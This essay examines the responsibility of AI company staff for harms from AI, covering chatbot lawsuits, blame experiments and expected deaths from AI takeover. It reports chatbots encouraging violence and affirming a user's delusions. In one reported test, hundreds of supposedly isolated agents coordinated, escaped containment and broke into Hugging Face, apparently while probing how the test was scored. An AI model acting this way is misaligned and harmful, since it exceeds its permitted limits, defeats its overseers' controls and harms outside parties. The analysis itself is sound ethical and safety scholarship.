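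Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, discusses an English case from 2023 in which a man named Chail told a chatbot that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied that this was wise and that he could do it, and the judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason for his crime. Krook thinks a human who gave the same replies would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Software cannot be an accessory, because the law does not regard it as having a mind, and so it cannot have a guilty one.

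If the model cannot do wrong, the company's staff cannot be its accomplices in the way that Tesch was an accomplice of the SS. They can still be responsible for their own acts, such as designing the model badly or releasing it too early, just as engineers can be for installing a faulty valve.

The last step, the user's own act, differs from case to case. It is doubtful that a 16-year-old in a mental health crisis acts freely enough for suicide, though deliberate, to break the chain of causation. A company that knows children in distress use its product may also have a duty to guard against suicide, just as the decorator who left his client's house unlocked had a duty to guard against theft.

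In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT had allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, let a suit over Soelberg's death continue alongside a suit in state court over Adams's. Seeborg was deciding a procedural point and did not rule on what caused either death, but he noted that whether the chatbot's design caused Adams's death was not necessarily the same issue as whether it caused her son's.

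A deliberate killing would normally break the causal chain. Here it might not, because Soelberg's delusions put his responsibility in doubt and his motive allegedly came from the chatbot. Still, no employee gave him that motive, and probably none had heard of him. If anyone at OpenAI is to blame for Adams's death, it is for carelessness about a product that agreed too readily with its users, a much lesser wrong than inciting a murder.

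OpenAI has a better argument about a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over the attack, arguing that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. A sane gunman who gets from a chatbot only what he could have found in a library is close to the textbook example of a free act that breaks the chain of causation. The argument would be weaker if the gunman's questions had made his purpose obvious.

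### Whom the families sue

The Raines sued Altman personally, along with ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. They describe the employees as executives, officers, managers and engineers who "participated in, directed, and/or authorized" decisions to bypass OpenAI's usual safety testing, and say they will name them once they know who they are. They accuse each person of taking part in a particular bad decision, not merely of working at OpenAI, so the claim would exclude the company's accountants and, presumably, the safety staff who asked for more time.

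Most other families have sued only companies and their leaders. The *Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), about another user's death, names Altman but no other employees. A 2024 suit against the chatbot company Character.AI named its two co-founders, according to a memorandum filed with the request to combine the California cases.

Others may also be to blame. Companies can pay far more than engineers can, and outsiders rarely know who made which decision. But the Raines' theory is a sensible moral test as well as a legal one, because it bases blame on what each person decided and knew. The Hamburg court apparently used a similar test in the Zyklon B case.

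### When an AI agent does the harm

A chatbot's replies usually do harm only if a person acts on them, but an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, can do harm without anyone else acting. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. Its investigators thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

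No person chose Hugging Face as a target. The philosopher Andreas Matthias anticipated this kind of case in 2004, when he coined the term "responsibility gap". In Krook's summary of the argument, we normally hold manufacturers responsible for defects in their products. But a machine that learns can behave in ways its manufacturer could not foresee or control, so it seems unfair to blame the manufacturer, and the machine cannot be responsible either. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

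One reply is that the developers chose to release or run a system they knew they could not predict. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a park cannot say which visitor it will attack, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. A person can foresee that some harm is likely without foreseeing any particular harm. Suppose an agent could go wrong in 1,000 independent ways, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening during a test. Its developers could truthfully say that they had no reason to expect any particular accident, but they had every reason to expect a chance of about 9.5 per cent (1 − 0.9999^1000) that at least one would happen.

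In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI staff had set the agents a hacking task, so a break-in outside the test was an obvious risk, even if no one could have guessed the victim or how many agents would cooperate. Whether anyone was careless depends on how well they had isolated the agents and what earlier tests had shown. OpenAI reported that it learned only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. The company evidently could not count on noticing an escape in time to stop it, which is a reason for stricter precautions beforehand.

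A defender of Matthias could object that even if the developers are to blame for taking a 9.5 per cent risk, they are not thereby to blame for the break-in. This objection has some force if blame should grow with the resulting harm. But if Ada and Ruth, the two careless technicians, are equally to blame despite their different luck, then blaming the developers for the risk leaves no blame unaccounted for.

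The reply to Matthias does not imply that parents are to blame for crimes their adult children commit, even though parents can't predict their children either. Grown children are responsible agents who can answer for themselves. If an AI agent could do the same, it could be blamed for the harm and there would be no responsibility gap. If it could not, it would be no more of an intervening free agent than the tiger is. A gap therefore requires a machine that is not responsible for its acts and developers who took reasonable care over a risk that was worth taking. That can happen, but the harm is then an accident for which nobody deserves blame, and such accidents were common long before computers.

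Accident victims may still need compensation, and the law can provide it without finding anyone at fault. Krook proposes holding developers strictly liable, meaning without proof of intent or carelessness, when their systems cause public harm or systemic risks. This could close the gap in the law, but a company could be convicted under such a rule even if none of its engineers had acted wrongly.

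### How people divide the blame

Jurors will bring their own intuitions to cases like these. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which British and American volunteers read about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. They rated how far each party had caused the losses and how much blame it deserved, on separate scales from 0 to 100. In the second experiment, the researchers recruited 159 people and varied who had decided on the hacking.

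| Who decided on the hacking | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user ordered it | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People blamed whoever had made the harmful decision, but they blamed humans more than AIs in the same role. When the third experiment reversed the roles, so that an AI ordered a person to hack the accounts, participants rated the AI instructor's blame at 57, compared with 87 for the human instructor.

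The fourth experiment, with 160 recruits, added the company that had developed the system. In one version, the company's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat its competitors, and a user then ordered the hacking. Participants rated the developer at about 80 for both cause and blame. They blamed the user more, but thought the developer had been better able to foresee the losses. In the other version, the developer had not run the tests, and the user had asked only for money. The developer's ratings for cause and blame did not differ significantly between the two versions, which suggests that people hold a company that skipped the tests as responsible as one that knew the danger and released the system anyway. However, the user's behaviour also differed between the versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of testing. The paper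 also prints the same paragraph of statistical results for the fourth and fifth experiments, so the fourth experiment's results call for some caution.

Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI. The idea of a responsibility gap would describe these volunteers' views poorly, since they readily blamed people for what an autonomous system had done.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found another way a machine's involvement can increase the blame on people. In four experiments with 296 to 602 participants each, people considered a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants. Nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Participants gave a human team member 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the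 other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that human member. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI has less autonomy. They did not register their plans in advance, and the experiments were about people who work with an AI, not those who build one.

These results may help predict how a jury will react, but they are weak evidence about who is actually to blame. The volunteers judged invented stories about banks in which nobody died, and they knew exactly what everyone had done. They also gave the AI blame scores of over 70. If current systems are not responsible agents, those scores are either mistaken or a loose way of saying that the system malfunctioned.

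The clearest reason for doubt comes from the fifth experiment, which reused the story of the user who only asks for money but described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user's average blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done nothing different. A company could probably make its engineers look less guilty by describing its product as a collection of parts.

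## Whether AI company staff answer for deaths that may never happen

The families suing OpenAI blame it for deaths that have already happened. Some AI researchers fear that a future system will kill most or all of humanity, and some of them work for the companies trying to build such systems. Those deaths may never happen, but we can't wait to find out before judging these employees, because if the fear is correct there may be no one left to judge them.

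### An exchange about Anthropic

In September 2024 the leader of a safety research group at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published *The Checklist*, an essay on what such a company must get right as its systems overtake human abilities. Part of the essay concerns the welfare of AI systems, and one reader complained that Anthropic's staff seemed too worried about causing suffering in their own AI products. A commenter on the essay then argued that people with this aversion to causing harm should have other problems with working at Anthropic. The commenter suspected that the company was responsible for more than a million expected deaths among people alive today. Most of these would come from Anthropic's AIs killing billions of people while taking over, from other developers stealing its methods and building AIs that did the same, or from thieves taking its trained models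 and causing huge wars.

Another commenter called this "just the paralysis argument", the philosophical argument that ordinary moral rules against doing harm would forbid almost everything. When someone objected that the case against Anthropic was a bit stronger than that, the same person added that it was weaker in one way, because most employees are "just participating in a process that might cause deaths".

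The case against working at Anthropic can be set out like this:

1. It is wrong to cause a serious risk of death, even when doing so would have better results overall.
2. Anthropic's work causes more than a million expected deaths.
3. Anthropic's employees do that work.
4. So anyone who accepts premise 1 should think it wrong to work there.

The reply is roughly this:

1. Almost everything people do causes some deaths in the long run.
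2. A rule against causing expected deaths would therefore forbid almost everything.
3. No acceptable rule forbids almost everything.
4. So a rule of this kind cannot show that it is wrong to work at Anthropic.

The remark about participation raises a separate doubt about whether an employee causes whatever the company causes. Someone who cares only about results can ignore the whole exchange, because a million expected deaths would count against Anthropic only if the company did not prevent more deaths than that.

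### Dividing up the expected deaths

A small increase in risk can amount to nearly a million expected deaths. If a company raises the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, that comes to 820,000 expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people alive. An AI takeover might leave many people alive, however. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* guesses that a takeover would kill about half of living people on average, and that extinction would be about 25 per cent likely. On that guess, raising the chance of a takeover by 0.01 percentage points would mean 410,000 expected deaths.

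Suppose the company has 5,000 employees and causes 820,000 expected deaths. At least three rules could assign responsibility for those deaths: each employee answers for all of them, for an equal share, or for the difference he or she makes to the total. The table applies these rules to two imaginary employees.

| Rule | An engineer whose replacement would do 95 per cent as much | A researcher without whom the company would cause 1 per cent more deaths |
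|---|---|---|
| Each person answers for the whole | 820,000 | 820,000 |
| Each person answers for an equal share | 164 | 164 |
| Each person answers for the difference he or she makes | 8.2 | −8,200 |

Under the first rule, the figures for all the staff add up to 4.1 billion, five thousand times the harm. The total can exceed the harm without contradiction, since courts also hold several people fully liable for one harm. But the chief executive and the cook get the same figure, and the researcher gets no credit for making the company safer. The figure therefore measures what the staff did as a group and is very little help in judging any one of them.

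Dividing the deaths equally among employees makes each person's share depend on the size of the staff. If the company hired 5,000 cleaners, each engineer's share would drop from 164 to 82, though the engineers would be doing the same work and the world would be no safer. So it would be a mistake to tell an employee that she has, in effect, killed 164 people.

The third rule is the most useful for someone deciding whether to take a job, because it compares what happens if she takes it with what happens if she doesn't. It is less useful for working out who is responsible for what the company does. If all 5,000 employees were like the engineer in the table, their figures would add up to only 41,000 expected deaths, and nobody would answer for the other 779,000. Parfit's two gunmen illustrate this problem with replaceability. An engineer therefore can't use the third rule to show that she had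 no part in what her company did.

The company's total could also be negative. Suppose somebody is going to build a very powerful AI, and a comparatively careful company has a 20 per cent chance of being first. The chance that everyone dies is 15 per cent if that company is first and 30 per cent if a rival is. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 30, or 27 per cent, with the careful company in the race, and 30 per cent without it. The company therefore lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, which saves 246 million lives in expectation.

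But this assumes the company doesn't make its rivals hurry. If the extra competition raises both the 15 and the 30 per cent by a ninth, the total returns to 30 per cent and the benefit disappears. Any larger increase makes the company harmful. People who agree on nearly everything else about AI risk can therefore disagree about whether Anthropic does good, because they guess differently about the size of this effect.

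### The paralysis argument

Mogensen and MacAskill (2021), in *The paralysis argument*, claim that the doctrine of doing and allowing has an absurd implication once we consider the distant effects of what we do. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, calls this doctrine the constraint against doing harm. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a critical blog post, quotes a short version of Mogensen and MacAskill's reasoning.

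For example, suppose a woman drives to the shop and holds up some other drivers. Some get home slightly later, which changes when they conceive and therefore which children they have. Over the centuries, the actions of those children and their descendants will save some people and kill others. She has no reason to expect more deaths than rescues. Say her trip leads to ten deaths and ten rescues that would not have happened if she had stayed at home.

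On a consequentialist view, these effects cancel out. But suppose she thinks doing harm counts three times as much as providing a benefit. If her trip leads to 10 deaths and 10 rescues, it scores 10 − 3 × 10, or −20. In general, if there are *n* deaths and *n* rescues, and harm has *w* times the weight of benefit, the score is −(*w* − 1) × *n*. When *w* is more than 1, the score is negative and falls as *n* grows. Staying at home also changes who lives and dies, but then she only allows the deaths. So she should apparently do as little as possible for the rest of her life.

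According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, non-consequentialists must accept paralysis, change some core part of their view, or join consequentialists in trying to improve the long-run future. Mogensen and MacAskill favour the last option in practice. If the woman devotes her life to work that does enormous good, its benefits may outweigh even the tripled harms. But anyone who takes this option has to ask, as consequentialists already do, whether Anthropic's work does enough good for the future.

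Most people would rather change the constraint. One of several ways to do this is to say that the woman does not do these distant harms, because other people's choices come between her trip and the deaths. This also answers part of the case against Anthropic. If thieves steal a model and a government uses it to start a war, many people have acted between the company's work and the deaths, although the company might still have had a duty to guard against theft. The reply does not work for an AI that kills people on its own initiative, unless the AI is itself a responsible agent.

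They could also limit the constraint to harms that a person has a particular reason to expect. The woman can't describe any way her trip is more likely to kill someone than to save someone. Anthropic's staff can describe several ways its work might kill people, and for some of them, describing these risks is part of the job. This seems the most convincing reply, but it doesn't rebut the case against Anthropic. That may also be why someone in the exchange thought that case a bit stronger than the usual paralysis argument.

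Or they could appeal to each person's prospects. The trip to the shop doesn't lower anyone's life expectancy in advance, so nobody can object to it. But people disagree about whether Anthropic makes everyone's prospects better or worse. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* instead accepts the first two premises of the paralysis argument, so it has to fault another part of the argument.

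Distinguishing participation from direct killing does not avoid both arguments, because a sensible constraint must cover some participants. A constraint that forbade only direct killing would not apply to the driver or the Anthropic employee, since each contributes to deaths only through others, but it would not apply to Bruno Tesch either, who supplied the gas that the SS used. The constraint most naturally covers contributions whose harm the person could foresee, which excuses the driver and condemns Tesch. It also covers an Anthropic employee who expects a substantial risk from her company's work, though her case is far from Tesch's, since he knew that people were dying and she knows only that they might.

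### A rule against racing toward extinction

On AI safety forums, some critics of the companies argue that nobody may race to build something that could well kill everyone. They see this constraint as an extension of the rule against murder. If several gangs are planning to kill Bob, you may not try to kill him yourself, even by a method slightly less likely to succeed. Likewise, the critics say, the existence of reckless AI companies does not permit anyone to start a somewhat less reckless one.

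Defenders of a company like Anthropic reply that this misdescribes the choice, because nobody at the company is trying to kill anyone and its rivals would carry on if it stopped. They compare the company to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who will probably die without it. The operation itself could kill the patient, but it lowers the total risk of death.

The critics answer that a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and that nobody has asked the rest of humanity for theirs. They also deny that the danger is inevitable. Governments could ban the largest training runs, and if a company announced that it was closing because its product might cause extinction, the public and its rivals' employees might take the danger much more seriously. If claiming inevitability were enough to excuse someone, a general could avoid responsibility for starting a war by saying that it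 was coming anyway.

Defenders also cite examples that do not depend on individual consent. Many people who hate nuclear weapons do not want their own country to give them up while its enemies keep theirs. During the Covid pandemic, governments used vaccines in ways that might have helped resistant strains to spread, because they expected the benefits to be much larger. In both cases people accept a new risk to the public to reduce a bigger one. Defenders also doubt that rules developed in ordinary life are reliable in a situation this strange.

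Even a deontologist who rejects absolute rules may find it hard to accept the defence. As *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument, and altruistic longtermism* explains, many deontologists think it wrong to kill one person to save three, because the benefit is too small compared with the harm, but permissible to kill one to save billions. The careful company in the earlier example has a 20 per cent chance of being first and a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone if it is, so it has a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction itself. It also removes a 6 per cent chance that a rival would have caused it. The company therefore prevents only two expected deaths for each one it causes, which looks worse than killing one person to save three.

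However, every person alive gains from the careful company, which lowers each person's risk of dying from 30 to 27 per cent, whereas the person killed to save three others gains nothing. In that respect the company is more like a vaccine with a rare fatal side effect than a surgeon who takes organs from a healthy person. If the figures were known to be right, the lack of consent would be a weak objection, since almost everyone would consent if they could.

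But nobody knows the figures, and the people most confident that the company lowers the risk are often the people it pays. A constraint is useful here because it stops people from acting on complicated calculations that happen to favour what they already want to do. So the murder analogy seems too strong as a description of what AI staff are doing, but it is a good warning against trusting their own estimates too much.

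### Broken norms and the camp guard

In *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander tries to work out when such constraints apply, starting from the rule against assassinating elected leaders. He argues that few of the people who believe killing a particular leader would save thousands of lives are right, so a stable society needs everyone to refrain from killing, including those few.

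One way to generalise this is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Alexander objects that this test would require Ukraine to disband its army, since the world would be better if every country did so, but it would be a disaster for Ukraine to do it alone. He then considers a rule against being the first to break a working norm. This rule lets Ukraine keep its army, since other countries have theirs, and still forbids assassination. But many bloggers already mislead their readers, and Alexander does not think this allows him to exaggerate a charity's merits. He tentatively settles on a third rule, that people should not do what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down in such a way that they would be cooperating while their enemy takes advantage of them.

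Alexander reports that some campaigners for a pause in AI development think there may be a constraint against supporting any AI company, even one whose product is 80 per cent likely to cause disaster when its rival's is 90 per cent likely to. Some people who work with the companies suspect that the campaigners are breaking a constraint against certain kinds of mass politics. He concludes that neither group is breaking a constraint at present. Many AI companies already employ tens of thousands of people between them, so the norm against supporting such companies is already broken.

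Alexander admits that his defence of supporting an AI company would also justify becoming a concentration camp guard if you expected to be only 90 per cent as brutal as the average guard, because prisoners would suffer less and the other guards have already broken the norm. The example comes from a poll on whether people would take the job under those conditions.

This seems to follow only from his second rule, which is about norms that are already broken. His third rule also requires that someone who keeps to the norm would lose to an enemy who breaks it. A man who refuses to be a guard does not lose to anyone, because the other guards are not competing with him. So the third rule forbids the job, as most people would want it to.

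The third rule's implications for AI staff are less clear. A country without an army is at the mercy of its neighbours, and people who refuse to build AI may be at the mercy of those who build it. If a careless rival's system kills everyone, it will kill the people who refused too. That makes an AI company more like Ukraine than like the guard. But an army can deter an invasion, while it is doubtful that building one dangerous AI does much to stop another. The Ukrainian excuse works only if the company protects people from its rivals, so the result of applying Alexander's rule again depends on the guess about competition.

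The guard also differs from most AI staff because he would beat prisoners with his own hands, and the beatings are certain. Someone who accepts a constraint against direct cruelty could consistently refuse that job and still take one that contributes a little to a risk. To test a constraint on participants, we would need a different question, such as whether to keep the camp's accounts a little badly. Many people would refuse that too, but probably with less confidence.

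### What the employee believes

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that deontological constraints depend on what a person thinks she is doing. Nobody thinks it is wrong to work for a company that uses AI to help puppies. The alleged constraint is against supporting a company that may well cause a catastrophe, so on this view an employee breaks it only if she believes that her company may well cause one. She can break it without believing that her work is forbidden. The essay suggests that critics who think an employee is wrong about the danger say so, instead of accusing her of breaking a rule that applies only to people who share their beliefs.

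The essay compares a guest who smashes a glass on purpose with one who drops it by accident. Only the first breaks the rule against destroying the host's things. Similarly, a person who repeats a falsehood she believes is not lying.

One objector replied that rules exist partly to coordinate people who disagree, and that a rule could not do this if it applied only to those who already shared the beliefs behind it. Another thought that "thou shalt not kill" would lose its force if we added conditions about what the killer believed. The reply was that people already read such conditions into it, since they drive cars knowing that driving sometimes kills and do not think the commandment forbids it.

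The reply about driving is fair, but the example of the two guests leaves out the most relevant case. A third guest might juggle the glasses, hoping not to break any but knowing that he probably will. Most AI staff who expect a serious risk are in his position, which the word "intent" does not describe well. The juggler acts wrongly because he knowingly takes this risk with things that are not his.

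A constraint based purely on belief would also bind only the employees who take the danger seriously. If they all obeyed it, the companies would keep only the people who weren't worried. And any employee could escape it by taking care not to learn anything alarming.

The remedy is to count what a person ought to have believed as well as what she did believe, so that ignorance that is her own fault doesn't excuse her. Her duty to find out about a danger grows with the possible harm and with the importance of her part in it. A researcher who designs training methods should know much more about how they might go wrong than a receptionist at the same company.

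Anyone who works at a leading AI company would find it hard to claim she never heard of the danger. In September 2026 an employee left Anthropic with a public warning, and Fortune (2026) reported that staff were asking former colleagues to consider whether to keep working on a technology that could cause a catastrophe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said publicly that racing to build self-improving AIs was risky. According to Fortune, both companies will have to describe their risks, perhaps including existential ones, in the documents they publish before selling shares to the public. An accountant who helped prepare those documents might know more about the danger than many engineers.

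Hearing a warning doesn't oblige anyone to believe it. A person who reads the arguments, talks to people who disagree and still concludes that the risk is tiny may be wrong, but she isn't culpably ignorant. The usual sign of culpable ignorance is that the person avoided the question or examined only the arguments that let her keep her job.

Some employees accept that the risk is high, so they can't plead ignorance of it. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligent systems safe and was not clearly on track to find one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote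 that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years.

These are estimates of the danger from AI in general, not of what Anthropic adds to it. A 10 per cent chance of extinction means 820 million expected deaths. If Anthropic were responsible for one-thousandth of that, its share would be the 820,000 in the earlier example, but someone who thinks the company makes AI safer would put its contribution below zero. Hubinger's estimate therefore doesn't show that he is doing wrong, though it does affect what kind of defence he needs. An excuse, such as ignorance, accepts that an act was wrong but denies that the person is to blame. Someone who knows the risk needs a justification instead, which is an argument that the work is right despite the risk.

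Someone can make that argument honestly and still be gambling. For example, a researcher might improve her company's models because she believes everyone is safer with a careful company in the lead, while thinking there is a one in four chance that she is badly mistaken. Her work does good on average only if the harm she would do if mistaken is less than three times the good she would do if right. She should at least have compared the two. If she did, and the comparison favoured going ahead, she may deserve respect for her candour, but she has still gambled on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

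### Tobacco, evil and negligence

In 2025, employees and critics of AI companies argued online about whether it is worse to work for an AI company or a tobacco company. Some said that taking a tobacco job requires a greater failure of character, even though AI could do much more harm. Others said that tobacco workers seem worse only because society has stigmatised them for decades. Tobacco kills 7 or 8 million people a year, while a superintelligent AI could kill about 8 billion.

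The second comparison sets a yearly total against a worst case, and it would be fairer to compare expected deaths. If Hubinger is right, the AI industry as a whole causes at least 820 million expected deaths over ten years, or 82 million a year, about ten times as many as tobacco. If the chance of extinction within a decade is less than about 1 per cent, AI causes fewer expected deaths than tobacco. The comparison therefore depends on a probability the two sides never agreed on. It also leaves out that adult smokers have some choice about the risk they take, while nobody can opt out of the risk of an AI takeover.

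Even if the AI industry is worse by this measure, its staff are not necessarily worse people. A tobacco executive knows that the product kills many of its regular users, whereas most AI staff don't believe they are killing anyone, and many believe they are helping. Their defenders conceded that some staff had been negligent or wilfully ignorant, and that this could be a serious fault. But they thought it was an ordinary one, since most people in the same job would fail in the same way.

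The critics answered that most people do not have the same job. Someone clever enough to get such an influential position, and ambitious enough to want it, takes on a duty to be careful with it. This seems right, because ordinary carelessness is more serious when the stakes are higher. Few people check their tyres before every drive, but we would not forgive an airline mechanic who skipped similar checks.

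Some of the critics wanted to call the staff evil and shame them into resigning. Others preferred to condemn the work. They argued that a person can do something evil without being evil, and that the insult would make it harder to persuade anyone to leave. This fits Quinn's point that an act's wrongness and the blame it deserves can vary separately. If AI does cause a catastrophe, building it will have been one of the worst things anyone has done, but many of the people who took part will have been at most careless.

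The argument also failed to separate blame from the duty to repair harm. One critic thought that if you sincerely campaigned for a politician who seemed honest, but he turned out to be corrupt and caused thousands of deaths, you would bear some responsibility. That is plausible if it means you should help to remove him, but less plausible if it means you deserve to be punished for what he did. Similarly, an AI employee who joined in good faith and later changed her mind about the danger could owe the public something, such as an honest account of what she saw, even if she was not to blame for joining.

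### If the danger is tiny or the benefits are large

Many people in the industry reject the debate's premise that their companies pose a serious risk of human extinction. Suppose an employee thinks the chance that her company will cause extinction is one in a billion. With 8.2 billion people alive, that amounts to 8.2 expected deaths. At American accident rates, a building firm with 8,200 workers would cause about as many deaths in ten years, and nobody blames its bookkeeper for them. If the employee is right, a constraint against risking extinction applies to her no more than a constraint against killing applies to a careful driver.

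She could have good reasons for her view. To kill everyone, an AI would need the ability, a goal that required it, access to the physical means, and enough time before people noticed. If each of these is unlikely, all four together are very unlikely. Experts have worried about the end of the world before, as when Teller asked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the air, and careful work showed it would not. She might also point out that people who say their own product is powerful enough to end the world stand to gain if others believe them.

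Bethe, though, could calculate how fast hot air loses energy. Nobody has a comparable calculation for AI, and unlikely steps can depend on one another, as the safeguards at Bhopal did. If the employee gives even a 1 per cent chance that Hubinger's estimate is right and hers is wrong, that alone puts the danger from AI in general at 1 in 1,000, far above one in a billion. She can reply that if a 1 per cent doubt were enough to change her behaviour, she would have to take every prediction of disaster seriously. That is a reasonable reply to a stranger, but a weaker one to colleagues whose job is to study the question.

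A sceptic can also do careful work without changing her mind. *The Checklist* proposes testing a company's safety policy by imagining it adopted by another developer whose leader thinks the fears are mostly nonsense. A good policy would still make that developer behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious. An employee who doubts the danger but follows such a policy fully, without looking for loopholes, has done most of what a worried colleague could ask of her.

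Other employees accept that there is a real risk but think the benefits are worth it. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose the company's work leads to medicines that prevent one death in ten, or 6 million a year. Bringing those medicines forward by about seven weeks would then save 820,000 lives, equal to the loss in the earlier example. The people who would die of cancer or heart disease during those seven weeks are as real as the possible victims of an AI. On this view, someone who demands that the company stop is also risking other people's lives and should have to justify it.

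The argument is stronger if AI might one day prevent nearly all deaths from disease and ageing. Each year of delay would then mean the deaths of about 60 million people, or 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. Someone who counted only people now living should therefore accept a year's delay only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Critics point out that taking a 0.7 per cent risk of extinction every year would give about an even chance of ending humanity within a century. But the defender need not take the risk every year, because there is no reason to keep taking it once the medicines exist.

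Even these assumptions do not show that rushing is right. If the risk is now as high as Hubinger thinks, several years of careful work might lower it by much more than 0.7 percentage points a year. Most people also care about the children and grandchildren who would never be born if humanity went extinct, and the more those lives count, the longer a delay is worth accepting. The benefits would also be spread differently from the risk. A dying man of 80 might accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for a cure, while a healthy child has much more to lose and less to gain.

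Another benefit is safety research. *The Checklist* treats staying close to the frontier as perhaps the company's top priority in its early stages, subject to demanding safety conditions, because researchers can't do much of the necessary safety work without access to the most advanced systems. An employee who improves those systems can therefore argue that her work enables the research that will make them safe. This argument holds only if the research succeeds soon enough and her improvements don't shorten the time available for it. Neither she nor the people who want her to stop can be sure whether those conditions will be met.

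An employee who relies on any of these benefits to defend her work can't consistently say that the possible deaths have nothing to do with her. Her contribution to the cures or the safety research passes through the same colleagues, managers and machines as any contribution to the deaths, so if they make her too remote to share the blame, she can't claim a share of the credit either.

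## Different jobs at an AI company, and joining, staying or leaving

The cook and the chief executive at an AI company both help it build its models, but hardly anyone would hold them equally responsible for the result. The table compares five jobs at an imaginary frontier AI company.

| Job | What the work contributes | What the person should know | What the person can influence | How easily the company could replace the person |
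|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Decides what to build and when to release it, and raises the money | What staff have learned about the danger, and what nobody has looked into | More than anyone else, within limits set by the board, investors and rivals | Many people would take the job, but they might decide differently |
| Capabilities researcher | Makes the models more capable | How the models work and how they might go wrong | His or her own project, and some research plans | Within weeks or months, though the best are scarce |
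| Safety researcher | Finds dangers and ways to reduce them, and may also improve the product | More about the danger than almost anyone | Test results, advice on releases, colleagues' opinions | With difficulty, if few people have the skills |
| Salesperson | Brings in money that pays for the next model | What the product can do, how customers use it, and the company's public warnings | Which customers to pursue and what to tell them | Easily |
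| Office cook | Saves the other staff time | What is in the news | Almost nothing | Very easily |

The size of a contribution is a poor guide to responsibility. Suppose that eating in the office saves each of 1,000 researchers 15 minutes a day. The 250 hours saved are about what 31 more researchers would work in a day. If ten cooks make the lunches, each adds as much research time as three researchers, but nobody would blame a cook three times as much as a researcher. The cook knows less, has no say in what the researchers do, and could be replaced by a caterer the day after he left. His position is close to that of Joachim Drosihn, the technician whom the Hamburg court acquitted. It would be different if he knew that the people he was feeding were about to commit a murder.

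The salesperson brings in money, most of which a colleague would probably have brought in anyway. But she also chooses what to tell customers, which may put her closer to causing a death than most researchers are. If she assures a hospital that an AI agent can safely order drugs, although the company's tests suggest otherwise, patients could die because of what she said. The fact that another salesperson would have told the same lie would not excuse her.

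A chief executive is hard to replace only if his successor would decide differently. If the board would dismiss anyone who cancelled the next model, he can't stop the company for long. He could still tell the public why he tried, and people would listen to him more than to anyone else in the table. He also has less excuse for ignorance, because he helps decide which dangers the company investigates.

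The two researchers' work can differ less than their titles suggest. A safety researcher might discover a method that makes the models more powerful, and a capabilities researcher might notice a dangerous flaw and insist on fixing it.

### Whether safety work makes anyone safer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, and Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gives much of the case for doing safety work at such a company. Staff there can study the most advanced models, publish what they find, set an example for the industry and warn governments with unusual authority. Carlsmith also thinks somebody has to learn how to make these systems safe, since many plans to slow AI development would only give people more time to do that work.

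Critics reply that safety work also speeds development. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it easier to sell, and sales pay for the next model. The companies also cite safety as a reason to build more powerful systems. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), both OpenAI and Anthropic hope that such systems will work out how to make their successors safe.

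For example, suppose a safety team's methods lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points but also improve the company's products, which brings the first really dangerous system forward by two months. If other people's safety research lowers the risk by 0.2 points a month, losing two months of it adds 0.4 points, and the team still does slightly more good than harm. If the system comes three months early instead, the lost research adds 0.6 points, and the team has made a catastrophe more likely.

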